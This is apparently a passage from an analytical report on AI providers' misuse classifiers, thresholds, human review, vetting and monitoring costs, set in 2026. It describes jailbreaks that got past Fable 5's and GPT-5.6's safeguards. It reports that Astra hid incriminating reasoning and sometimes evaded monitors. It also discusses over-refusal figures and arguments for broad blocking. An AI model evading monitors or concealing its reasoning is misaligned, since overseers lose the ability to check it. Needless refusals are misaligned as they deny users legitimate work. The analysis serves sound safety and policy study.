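A case in Brazil shows how serious those effects can be. OpenAI cited several news reports in support of its referrals, including one about a 36-year-old farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI sent information about him to the FBI, which passed it to the Brazilian authorities. They held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and ordered him to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI supplied only his messages,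 without ChatGPT's replies. The available facts don't establish whether the referral saved a child's life or put an innocent man in jail.

OpenAI says its referrals have helped disrupt violent plots. But Rijo points out that the company gave no breakdown by country or type of threat, no number of arrests or charges, and no figure for an earlier quarter. Without this information, readers can't calculate the precision of the referrals or tell how much the newer criteria increased them. OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. It has promised relevant data but hasn't committed to including the number of bans or a breakdown of referrals by country.

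### Harm to reviewers

Reviewers who read threats or view images of child abuse all day can suffer lasting psychological harm. Automated review reduces the number of reviewers needed, so fewer people are exposed, but those who remain see harmful material more often. In the earlier example, a general reviewer saw a harmful exchange about once every two days. After automated review, a specialist who reads 24 cases a day would see three or four harmful ones. The provider could limit this exposure by shortening shifts or rotating staff between tasks, but either would require more reviewers.

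OpenAI's descriptions of its process cover reviewers' training, supervision and duty of confidentiality. They don't mention counselling or limits on exposure.

Biology and cybersecurity cases may disturb reviewers less, but the material can be dangerous for them to have. The most important cases to check are those in which a jailbreak worked, so the model's answer may contain the instructions the provider is trying to keep secret. Even if the provider found enough specialists, it would have to vet them and control what they could copy.

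### Privacy and data that nobody may keep

If human reviewers read every flagged exchange in the example, they would read about 500,000 harmless ones a day, or more than 180 million a year. Screening the flags with automated review first would cut that to about 1.8 million a year. Some users would still object to a company's software analysing their conversations, but far fewer would have a person read what they wrote about their health, work or family.

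OpenAI says it limits reviewers' access to user information and keeps the work on secure systems. These measures reduce the risk of leaks but don't give users the privacy they may have expected. Someone who fears that a conversation about violent thoughts could reach the police may stop discussing those thoughts, including with a chatbot that would have encouraged them to get help.

People could also trigger false alarms deliberately. When OpenAI first described its referral policy, Futurism asked how the company would determine a user's location and how it would guard against swatting, in which someone impersonates another person and makes threats so that armed police go to the victim's home. A reviewer who sees only the conversation may have no way to tell who wrote it. Checking would require more personal information, which would further reduce privacy.

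Privacy rules can also prevent human review. Some businesses, such as hospitals and law firms, may want a contract under which the provider doesn't keep their requests or the model's answers. Classifiers can still check the text as it passes through the provider's servers and block it if necessary, but reviewers can't read it later because it isn't stored.

The provider might keep a score, a category and the time of each flag if the contract allows it. It could then contact the customer if the number of flags rises. But a hospital's researchers and someone using a stolen hospital password could produce the same records, and the reviewer would have to ask the hospital which it was. The provider could make an exception and store flagged text, but at a false positive rate of 5% on biology questions, it would store one in 20 of the researchers' harmless questions. Without an exception, it has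 to rely more on real-time blocks, and no one can later check from its records whether those blocks were correct.

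## How strictly providers set their thresholds

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it began storing all traffic to the model for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to study new attacks and mistaken blocks. Three days later, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, it acknowledged that this policy "carries real costs for us with customers". By September it had announced an alternative for business customers, which keeps their data in cloud storage they control, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*.

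Customers also press providers to block fewer requests, and a provider that does so may let more harmful ones through. A provider that fears a disaster or a government order may block far more than it needs to.

### Customers who want fewer blocks

Providers have known for years that needless refusals annoy people. When Anthropic announced its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it acknowledged that earlier Claude models had often refused harmless requests because they misread the context. A competitor, xAI, had already used the problem to market its chatbot Grok, which it introduced in November 2023 with a promise to answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems rejected.

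In September 2025, ChatGPT users protested when they noticed that OpenAI was moving emotional or sensitive conversations from the model they had chosen to a stricter one. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, replied that the switch was temporary and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The next month, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, which had made it less useful to many people. He said the company planned to relax the limits.

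Within three days of Fable 5's release, Anthropic noted that many users had called its safeguards overly broad. On September 1, it released an upgraded version, Fable 5.1, whose safeguards intervened less often. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

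Perla gave no figures, and his business benefits when customers use several models. Better evidence would compare cancellation rates between users who had requests blocked by a classifier and similar users who had none blocked. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI includes such a comparison in its announcements.

Companies appear to compete on how rarely their safeguards intervene. Anthropic advertised the drop in interventions as a feature of Fable 5.1. The Rundown AI's *Fable 5.1 restarts frontier competition with fewer interruptions and new cost tradeoffs* describes the drop as part of the race with OpenAI, which released GPT-6 Astra two days later.

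### Moving a threshold or improving a classifier

A provider can reduce complaints in minutes by raising a classifier's threshold, but the classifier will then miss more harmful requests. A more accurate classifier can reduce both false positives and missed harmful requests, but it takes weeks to build.

Suppose the scores of harmless requests form a bell curve, and the scores of harmful requests form another of the same width with a higher average. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations (the usual measure of a bell curve's width), is the classifier's separation. These are the results for two classifiers at three thresholds:

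| Harmless requests flagged | Recall with a separation of 3 | Recall with a separation of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 66% | 92% |
| 0.05% | 39% | 76% |

Raising the weaker classifier's threshold to cut false positives from 5% to 0.5% lowers recall from 91% to 66%. Switching to the better classifier cuts false positives by the same amount and keeps recall at about 92%. When harm is rare, the two changes look nearly identical in live traffic because both lower the flag rate by about 90%.

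Anyone who knows both error rates can estimate the separation:

separation = z(recall) + z(1 − false positive rate)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(99%) is 2.33. OpenAI publishes suitable figures for its models' own refusals in biology, measured without the classifiers. A model has no single threshold for refusing, but training can make it more or less cautious in much the same way. The last column is calculated from the severe and harmless requests:

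| Model | Unsafe answers to severe requests | Unsafe answers to dual-use requests | Harmless requests wrongly refused | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10.0% | 7.9% | 15.2% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | 4.5% | 30.4% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 7.4% | 8.3% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 8.9% | 1.1% | 3.9 |

Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, unsafe answers to severe requests fell by more than half, but wrongful refusals doubled. The two models were equally good at telling requests they should refuse from those they should answer, as would happen if OpenAI had only moved a threshold. GPT-5.5 was better at this for severe requests, since wrongful refusals fell by almost three quarters and unsafe answers barely rose. GPT-5.6 Sol was better still, but it was also more permissive. Wrongful refusals nearly disappeared, while unsafe answers became somewhat more common, which OpenAI calls "a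 slight safety regression".

Whether this last trade was worthwhile depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If one biology request in 10,000 is harmful, as in the earlier example, Sol's extra misses would outweigh the benefit of fewer false alarms only if a miss were more than about 48,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The earlier figures of $100,000 for a miss and $10 for a false alarm give a ratio of 10,000, so Sol's balance would be better than GPT-5.5's. The classifiers would also catch some of the extra misses.

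The same calculation suggests that OpenAI moved in the other direction with Astra, toward a stricter threshold. SecureBio's results imply a separation of 2.7 for Sol with its safeguards on and 2.6 for Astra. Astra's system rejected more harmful requests and more harmless ones, as a stricter threshold alone would produce. Real scores don't follow neat bell curves, so this is only a rough indication.

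By reporting recall at a fixed false positive rate, a provider can show that better detection doesn't come from a stricter threshold. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports recall this way for a check that Anthropic runs after each of Claude's answers. The system adds a short instruction, and Claude states whether the conversation may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. The server has already processed the conversation, so the check needs little extra computation.

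At a 1% false positive rate, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The true shares could be lower, because both systems may miss the same attacks. A 1% false positive rate would be far too high for blocking, but this check runs after the answer, so a mistake doesn't interrupt the user. According to Zhang and colleagues, the check has detected large-scale misuse that other methods missed and has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers.

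### Fable 5's safety margin

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. In April 2026, Anthropic gave their predecessor, Mythos Preview, only to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure companies because Anthropic didn't yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release. By June, it thought its safeguards were strong enough to release Fable 5 to everyone, but described them as "still stricter than would be ideal".

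In cybersecurity, the strictness came from a wide safety margin. Anthropic sorts requests into four classes:

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, theft of data | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better control who has access |
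| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The margin covers much of the third class and some of the fourth. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request must look very clearly safe to get through, and that Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

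A wide margin also helps against jailbreaks. Suppose harmful requests normally score at least 8 out of 10, and a jailbreak lowers every score by 2. A harmful request that would have scored 8 now scores 6, which gets it past a threshold of 7 but not a threshold of 5. With the threshold at 5, the jailbreak lets through only requests that would normally score between 5 and 7. Most of those are harmless, which is also why the lower threshold is so annoying for honest users. A jailbreak that lowered scores by 4 would get the same harmful request past both thresholds.

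Biology had no such gradations at launch. Earlier Claude models had blocked a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, and Anthropic was no longer sure this was enough. In one test, Mythos-class models were better than specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

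Anthropic made its first concession to critics within about a day. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers had accused the company of "secret sabotage" over its plan to weaken some answers about AI development without telling users. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* also objected mainly to the limits on answers about AI development. It described the cybersecurity and biology filters as quite sensitive and potentially frustrating, but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use them and was being consistent.

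Anthropic could make the hidden limits visible quickly because this didn't require a better classifier. Narrowing the other filters took months.

### The export-control order

On the afternoon of June 12, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. This was the first time a government had caused a company to withdraw general access to a model.

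The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. In its statement that day, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of the bypass. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws.

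Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. According to Anthropic, the bypass had given access to routine defensive work that fell within the safety margin.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic lists debugging among the benign uses that its classifiers are not intended to block, so by its own standard the change made the system worse for users doing this work.

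The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve" the model, as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports.

The 99% figure covers only the specific technique that Amazon reported, so it doesn't show how many other attacks the new classifier stops. An attacker who changed the method might succeed more often. The classifier also flags more harmless coding requests, but Anthropic doesn't say how many more, so outsiders can't calculate how many it flags for each additional attack it stops.

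### Narrower rules in August

In early August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier, and the new one cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, describes the change as a loosening, while Anthropic says the classifier has become better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones.

Both descriptions are partly right, because Anthropic also changed what it wanted to block. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to set out in detail which harmless uses were exempt, asked experts for comments, then produced new training data and retrained the classifier. The new rules plainly allowed a question about a blood test, which at launch fell under a subject that Anthropic was blocking almost entirely. Fallbacks would therefore have become less frequent even if the classifier had been no better at recognising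 dangerous biology.

Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. It doesn't report recall for either version, so readers can't work out how well each one separates dangerous requests from harmless ones. Fallbacks dropped by 85%, but recall on dangerous requests could have risen, stayed the same or fallen slightly.

The September figures for Fable 5.1 have the same gap. Axios reports 85% fewer interventions on biology and medical questions, which matches the August result and probably refers to the same change. It also reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. ITPro describes this as a 60% reduction in false positives, which is a slightly different measure.

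Suppose 10 of every 100 interventions had been correct, and the new classifier cuts interventions by 60%, leaving 40. If it still makes all 10 correct interventions, false positives fall from 90 to 30, or by 67%. If it makes none of them, false positives fall from 90 to 40, or by 56%. The reduction in false positives is therefore similar whether recall stays the same or falls to zero.

The safeguards on Anthropic's current model, Fable 5.2, are still what the company calls "intentionally broad," so they often block virologists and people who test security systems.

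### Speed as a reason for strictness

Anthropic defends the broad filters by saying that without them it would have had to delay Fable 5 for "weeks or months" while it refined the biology classifier.

The dates support that estimate. The new classifier arrived about eight weeks after launch, and the export-control order kept the model offline for nearly three of those. People who didn't need help with biology had more than five weeks of access they would have missed if Anthropic had waited. Biologists were little worse off than they would have been with a delay, since their blocked requests went to an Opus model they would have been using anyway. But they had to deal with interruptions and, like Patro, lost Fable on work that only resembled biology.

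Providers can also reverse a strict setting more easily than a disaster. They can loosen a filter once they have seen which harmless requests it catches, and live traffic includes many that testers wouldn't think of. OpenAI gives the same reason for starting conservatively with GPT-5.6 and adjusting later.

Critics can reply that the launch should be compared with a same-day launch under narrower rules, because comparing it with a delay makes Anthropic's decision look better. Anthropic had been running Mythos Preview since April, and rewriting the biology rules took only "several weeks". Anthropic might have finished the new rules by June if it had started earlier or assigned more people. But it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams, so it probably had few people to spare for biology.

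An early release also brings in revenue, but users who hit the filters bear part of the burden. The Rundown AI notes that a defensive security investigation can lose value if the model keeps interrupting it. Access on June 9 was much less useful to a customer whose investigation was interrupted this way than to someone writing ordinary software.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Astra

OpenAI also became stricter that summer. In its safety document for GPT-5.6, published on July 9, it reported that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. It acknowledged that this could inconvenience harmless users.

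The tenfold increase in blocked activity is hard to interpret. If users' requests and OpenAI's way of counting them stayed the same, the earlier safeguards blocked at most a tenth of the potentially harmful activity. But OpenAI also says that its reasoning monitor performed about as well on difficult tests as the one for GPT-5.5, so the increase must have come largely from other changes, such as the new activation classifiers or wider rules about what to block.

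"Potentially harmful" also includes work that defenders do. OpenAI restricts large-scale vulnerability searches and exploit chaining for anyone outside its trusted access programme, though a security company might need to do both. OpenAI doesn't report the precision of its blocks. If precision stayed the same, mistaken blocks rose tenfold along with total blocks.

Stricter rules don't guarantee a robust system, as the UK AI Security Institute's universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 showed. Finding and closing such gaps is expensive, whereas lowering a threshold costs the provider almost nothing up front. OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of more than 700,000 A100 GPU hours, which would cost about $1 million at an assumed $1.50 an hour.

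On September 1, OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks to strengthen its protections. It had concluded that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Even after the delay, OpenAI expected the safeguards to be strict enough at launch to create "more friction than we ultimately intend."

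Some of that friction comes from Astra's monitor for unauthorised actions. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API stops. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

Astra is evidence that a provider can delay a release and still block too much. After several weeks of extra work, its safeguards still weren't precise enough to meet OpenAI's own goals. Anthropic might have delayed Fable 5 by a month and still launched it with a filter that annoyed biologists.

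### Whether competition makes filters too loose

Competition does not seem to be the main influence pushing providers to loosen their filters. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were competing to offer the most capable model, and their customers were complaining. Anthropic still launched Fable 5 with its widest safety margin, OpenAI followed a month later with far more blocking in cybersecurity, and Astra launched with a warning about friction.

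Competition may even have made the first filters stricter. A filter that blocks a whole subject takes less time to build than a precise one, so a company in a hurry has a reason to launch with the cruder filter. Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". It gave the benefit to users as its reason for speed, but it also had a commercial reason, because rivals were close behind.

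After a launch, customers who run into false positives complain at once, and they can switch to a rival's product. The provider may never learn about misuse that its filters miss, especially if the attacker succeeds quietly. A company that adjusts its filters in response to feedback will therefore tend to make them more lenient, even if nobody decides to accept more risk.

GPT-5.6 Sol's biology training could be an example, since wrongful refusals fell and unsafe answers rose. But that change may well have been an improvement under the cost rule, and OpenAI tightened its cybersecurity filters in the same release. Fable 5.1 is a weaker example because, although its interventions fell, nobody outside Anthropic can tell without recall figures whether it misses more attacks.

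Both companies in these cases say they would delay a model for safety reasons, and OpenAI did so with Astra. We can learn little from them about a provider that markets itself on answering what others refuse. Such a provider could gain customers by loosening its filters further and would be less likely to publish the results.

### Whether fear makes filters too strict

The export-control order came three days after Fable 5's launch, so the wide margin at launch can't have been a response to it. Anthropic could have anticipated trouble, since it had worked with the US government on testing the safeguards beforehand. It also had a direct reason for caution, because it had found that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help with biology that was unavailable elsewhere. The availability of other models would therefore have done little to reduce the risk Fable 5 added.

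The classifier that Anthropic added before Fable 5's return is much better evidence. According to the company, several weaker models could provide everything that the reported bypass gave users. Blocking such help prevents almost no damage, so under the cost rule even a few false alarms are too many. Anthropic still accepted more false alarms while the order kept its best model off the market.

That was a reasonable choice for the company. Suppose a suspension costs a provider $200 million, and one in 10 million borderline answers leads to a suspension. Each borderline answer then has an expected cost of $20, twice the $10 assumed earlier for a false alarm, even if none harms anyone. The provider should block these answers to protect itself, and its customers lose legitimate help as a result.

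The government's caution may have been justified, though. Anthropic tested whether other models could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, which were simple. The same technique might have led Fable 5 to harder flaws that other models couldn't find, and Anthropic wants to block that kind of search. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique abilities, but the company had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion. The government hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't check how much risk officials saw.

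Anthropic argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied that standard to every provider. This follows if the company is right that no provider can prevent every narrow jailbreak. A provider could then reduce the risk of a recall only by blocking more harmless requests, and could never eliminate it.

Public anger can have a similar effect without an order. In 2025, Altman said OpenAI had restricted ChatGPT out of caution about vulnerable users, which had made it worse for many others. Governments sometimes push for looser safeguards instead. In February 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company declined to supply a model without safeguards against its use for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

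As a remedy, Anthropic proposes a common scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scale rates a jailbreak on four criteria: how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The overall rating runs from 0 to 4, and a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 whatever its other scores.

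On Anthropic's evidence, the bypass that took Fable 5 offline would probably have rated close to 0. A government using the scale could respond to such a finding without a recall, and providers would have less reason to block harmless debugging. But the first score depends on comparisons with other models, and the company under investigation may be the first to run them. Officials would need to repeat those tests before relying on the rating.

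## Where providers spend on protection

Computing power, skilled staff and users' patience are limited, so providers apply their most resource-intensive safeguards to a few severe harms and to their most capable models. They loosen safeguards for users whose identity and work they have checked. Anthropic's proposed severity scale would help a provider make a similar decision about which jailbreaks need an urgent response.

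### Severe harms and common ones

The real-time filters that OpenAI describes for GPT-5.6 cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, where it thinks misuse could be catastrophic. OpenAI's planning scenarios for cybersecurity are an attack on industrial control systems, a self-spreading attack on widely used software, and a multibillion-dollar break-in to international banking systems.

For harassment, hate, sexual content and gore, OpenAI relies much more on the model's training. It tests the model on these subjects without classifiers and monitors the results after launch. To forecast how often GPT-5.6 Sol would break the rules, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had Sol write a new final answer to each, and labelled the answers automatically. It forecast 8.6 harassing answers, about 20 bad answers about mental health, and about 70 answers with prohibited sexual content per 100,000.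 In a check on GPT-5.5, the simulated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.2.

On the example service with a billion exchanges a day, that would mean 86,000 harassing answers, compared with 1,000 seriously harmful biology exchanges. If a harassing answer does $20 of damage and a harmful biology exchange does $100,000, as in the earlier example, the daily damage would be $1.7 million for harassment and $100 million for biology, so biology deserves far more protection. If other tools already offered most of the same help and the damage per biology exchange fell to $1,000, harassment would be the larger problem. The ranking depends on the estimate of catastrophic damage, which is the least certain number.

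The same figures suggest that, if a false alarm costs $10, a provider should block an answer for harassment only when the chance that it is harassing exceeds one in three. For biology, the threshold is about one in 10,000. A provider would therefore have no reason to give a harassment classifier a wide safety margin.

Fraud is hard to recognise from text alone, since an email asking customers to confirm their account details could come from a bank or from someone imitating one. OpenAI trains its models to handle such requests, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra responded more safely than Sol to requests for help with fraud when working as an agent. Reviewing the whole account may reveal more than checking one message, because a fraudster might ask for emails in the names of ten different banks.

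Self-harm gets more attention than fraud or harassment. OpenAI screens for it with Safety Reasoner and has moved sensitive conversations to a stricter model. Blocking is a poor response because an empty reply could hurt someone in distress, even when the classifier is right. Improving the answer may achieve more. In OpenAI's simulation, Sol gave roughly 40% fewer bad responses about mental health than GPT-5.5 through changes in the model alone.

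### Filters that also protect the provider

Some of Anthropic's classifiers serve its business as well as the public. These include classifiers that block users from working on competing AI models or extracting the reasoning of Anthropic's own model. A competitor could use that reasoning for distillation (training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one).

Anthropic gives safety reasons for these limits. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it argues that distillation could spread nearly the same abilities to models released without proper safeguards. In its explanation of the limits on AI development, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic says that recent models can speed up their own development and that its terms already forbid using Claude to build competing models. It adds that enforcing this rule through safeguards avoids helping "the actors most willing to violate these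 terms".

Critics objected to more than the secrecy of the original limits. Understanding AI reports that Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called the plan "shockingly hostile". The Next Web (2026) describes critics who saw the plan as protectionist because Anthropic had trained Claude on scraped, copyrighted text before it began policing other companies. Anthropic was also preparing to go public at a valuation of $965 billion.

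The boundary is also unclear to small companies. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026) explains that even his small travel app uses search and ranking models he trained himself. This work has little to do with building a rival to Claude, but Anthropic acknowledges that harmless machine learning work can trigger the classifier.

At launch, Anthropic expected the limits to affect 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* (2026). If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would affect at least 30% of it. AI developers probably send much more than average, which would lower that share, but the 0.03% figure is still a poor measure of how the limits affect them.

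Anthropic apologised for hiding the limits and made them visible, but told Fortune that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. robotwave's *AI Waves 13* reports that the company had to catch a wider range of requests once the safeguard was visible. This is probably because people who see that a request was blocked know to reword it, so the classifier has to catch the reworded versions as well.

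The safety argument is strongest for preventing distillation, since a copied model may have no safeguards. It is weaker for the ban on helping competitors, which Anthropic bases on its commercial terms. The ban applies equally to competitors with excellent safeguards and those with none, while a rule designed purely for safety would distinguish between them.

### Stronger models get more checks

Providers extend their filters as models become more capable. The filters described in Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filters for Fable 5 also cover cybersecurity, distillation, and most ordinary biology and chemistry.

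OpenAI also varies protection within a single model family. It rates all three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna) as "High" capability in biology and cybersecurity, the second-highest level in its safety framework. But only Sol and Terra have the activation classifiers that can pause an answer. OpenAI says it matched the safeguards to each model's abilities. On a set of hacking exercises, Sol scored 96.7%, Terra scored between Sol and the older GPT-5.5, and Luna scored between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4.

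OpenAI can't save much computation by leaving the activation classifiers off Luna, because these probes need so little. But it has to train and tune them separately for each model, and every suspicious answer requires a second check. That check costs about the same whichever model wrote the answer, so it raises the cost of a cheap model's answer by a larger percentage. Pausing for the check would also undermine Luna's main advantage, speed.

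Attackers can exploit this approach by choosing the model with fewer checks. OpenAI offers Luna as an alternative when it delays a request to Sol. This is reasonable as long as Luna can't provide much dangerous help, but Luna already outperforms GPT-5.4 on the hacking exercises, and OpenAI also rated GPT-5.4 "High" in cybersecurity. As cheap models improve, providers will have to give them the more expensive checks or accept more risk.

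### Vetting in place of strict filters

A classifier can assess the content of a request but usually can't identify who sent it. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM's X-Force security team, found that Fable refused anything loosely related to cybersecurity, even a request to read a blog post, according to robotwave. Trusted-access programmes address this by checking the person or organisation as well as the text.

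Vetting users can justify looser filters, as the earlier biology example shows. In that example, one flagged request in 527 was harmful, and the provider blocked anything with more than about a one in 10,000 chance of harm. Suppose vetting keeps out 95% of the harmful requests without excluding honest biologists. Only about one in 10,500 flagged requests from vetted users would then be harmful, so the provider should allow them. The classifier is no more accurate, but the provider can allow these requests because it knows more about who is sending them.

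OpenAI and Anthropic each have, or have announced, programmes for both subjects:

| Programme | Who can apply | What it allows | Some of the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities, testing patches | Proof of identity; extra account security for individuals |
| OpenAI, biology | Life-sciences organisations | Some higher-risk dual-use research | Review of the institution and its intended use |
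| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Organisations, and individuals at one tier | Security work that the usual classifiers may interrupt | Identity checks, security controls, data retention |
| Anthropic, biology (as planned in June 2026) | A small number of researchers at life-sciences organisations | Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry filters | Cybersecurity filters stay on |

OpenAI still monitors vetted users and blocks the most dangerous requests. A mistake can also leave a verified user subject to the ordinary filters, as happened to the programmer whose Codex requests OpenAI kept rerouting.

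Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Applicants describe their organisation and security work and confirm that they have the required security controls. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. Customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud may wait about five more business days for Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards.

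Applicants bear much of the burden. By December 15, 2026, members of the Defense tier must adopt phishing-resistant login and stop using API keys, the secret codes that let software connect to the model. Until then, their keys expire every seven days. These rules make sense because a stolen account would give an attacker the looser filters without any vetting. Most members must also let Anthropic store their data to look for misuse, and the programme requires human review of automated flags by default.

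Neither company publishes what it spends on vetting. Suppose a review takes two hours at $100 an hour, and a mistaken block costs the user $10. A biologist who sends 20 messages a day with a 5% false positive rate gets one mistaken block a day, so vetting pays for itself in 20 days. At the ordinary rate of 0.05%, someone who sends as many messages would be wrongly blocked once every 100 days, and the review would take more than five years to pay for itself. Vetting specialists is therefore practical, but vetting every user would be far too expensive.

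Providers sometimes subsidise the people they most want to reach. When OpenAI launched its cybersecurity programme in February 2026, it committed $10 million in API credits to defenders and invited researchers to apply separately if they needed even fewer restrictions.

Some honest users can't join these access programmes. Anthropic admits individuals only to its Defense tier, and they need a paid plan. OpenAI's biology programme is for organisations, so an independent biologist has no obvious way to join. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It also considers whether the laws that apply to an applicant could force the applicant to hand over access. The US government helps review every organisation that applies for the Specialized tier, which could make the process harder for some foreign defenders.

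A security company whose staff use Claude on a client's systems also needs separate approval for each service it offers. Anthropic isn't yet accepting applications for products that clients operate themselves, such as vulnerability scanners. This leaves out small businesses that can't do their own security work and would rather buy a tool.

Neither company states in its programme description how many applicants it rejects or how often vetted users misuse their access. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the vetting comes close to the 95% in the example.

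### Testing before release

OpenAI spent 700,000 GPU hours searching for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, equivalent to running 1,000 A100 chips for 29 days. At rental rates of $1 to $3 per GPU hour, this would cost $0.7 million to $2.1 million.

The cost is modest for a company of OpenAI's size. Even the highest estimate comes to less than a hundredth of a cent per exchange when spread over a month on a service with a billion exchanges a day. The search continues after launch, so the total exceeds 700,000 hours.

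Providers still need human testers as well as computers. OpenAI also gave four private testing organisations access for over a month and let them read the safety reasoner's internal reasoning, which real attackers can't see. It fixed the weaknesses they reported before launch. The UK AI Security Institute had similar access and expected further testing to find more jailbreaks, so neither the computing nor the human testing made the system secure.

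Anthropic's main safeguards expense before Fable 5 seems to have been staff. It doubled its cybersecurity safeguards staff by moving people from other teams, but it doesn't say how many moved or what work they left, so outsiders can't estimate the cost. In external tests, bug hunters spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

Some protection work continues for as long as the model is available. After the export-control order, Anthropic announced a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports 24 hours a day. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes about five full-time employees, allowing for holidays and illness.

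### Monitoring after release

OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions runs whenever Astra uses tools for a customer. The company calls the monitor's computing cost "significant" but gives no figure. If the monitor costs a tenth as much per token as Astra and reads everything once, it adds about 10% to the cost of those tasks.

Monitoring costs more as customers use the model more, unlike a test before launch. Agent tasks are especially expensive to monitor because they can involve hundreds of steps, and each step may add commands, files and search results for the monitor to process.

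Providers can't easily judge how much monitoring a model needs. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI may therefore have to spend more on each task to detect the same share of bad behavior.

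### Holding a model back

A provider can also delay a release until its safeguards are ready, which may cost much more than testing. Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a recent example from the essay, in which Anthropic "paused the general release of new frontier models" and pushed back some launches because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough for more capable models.

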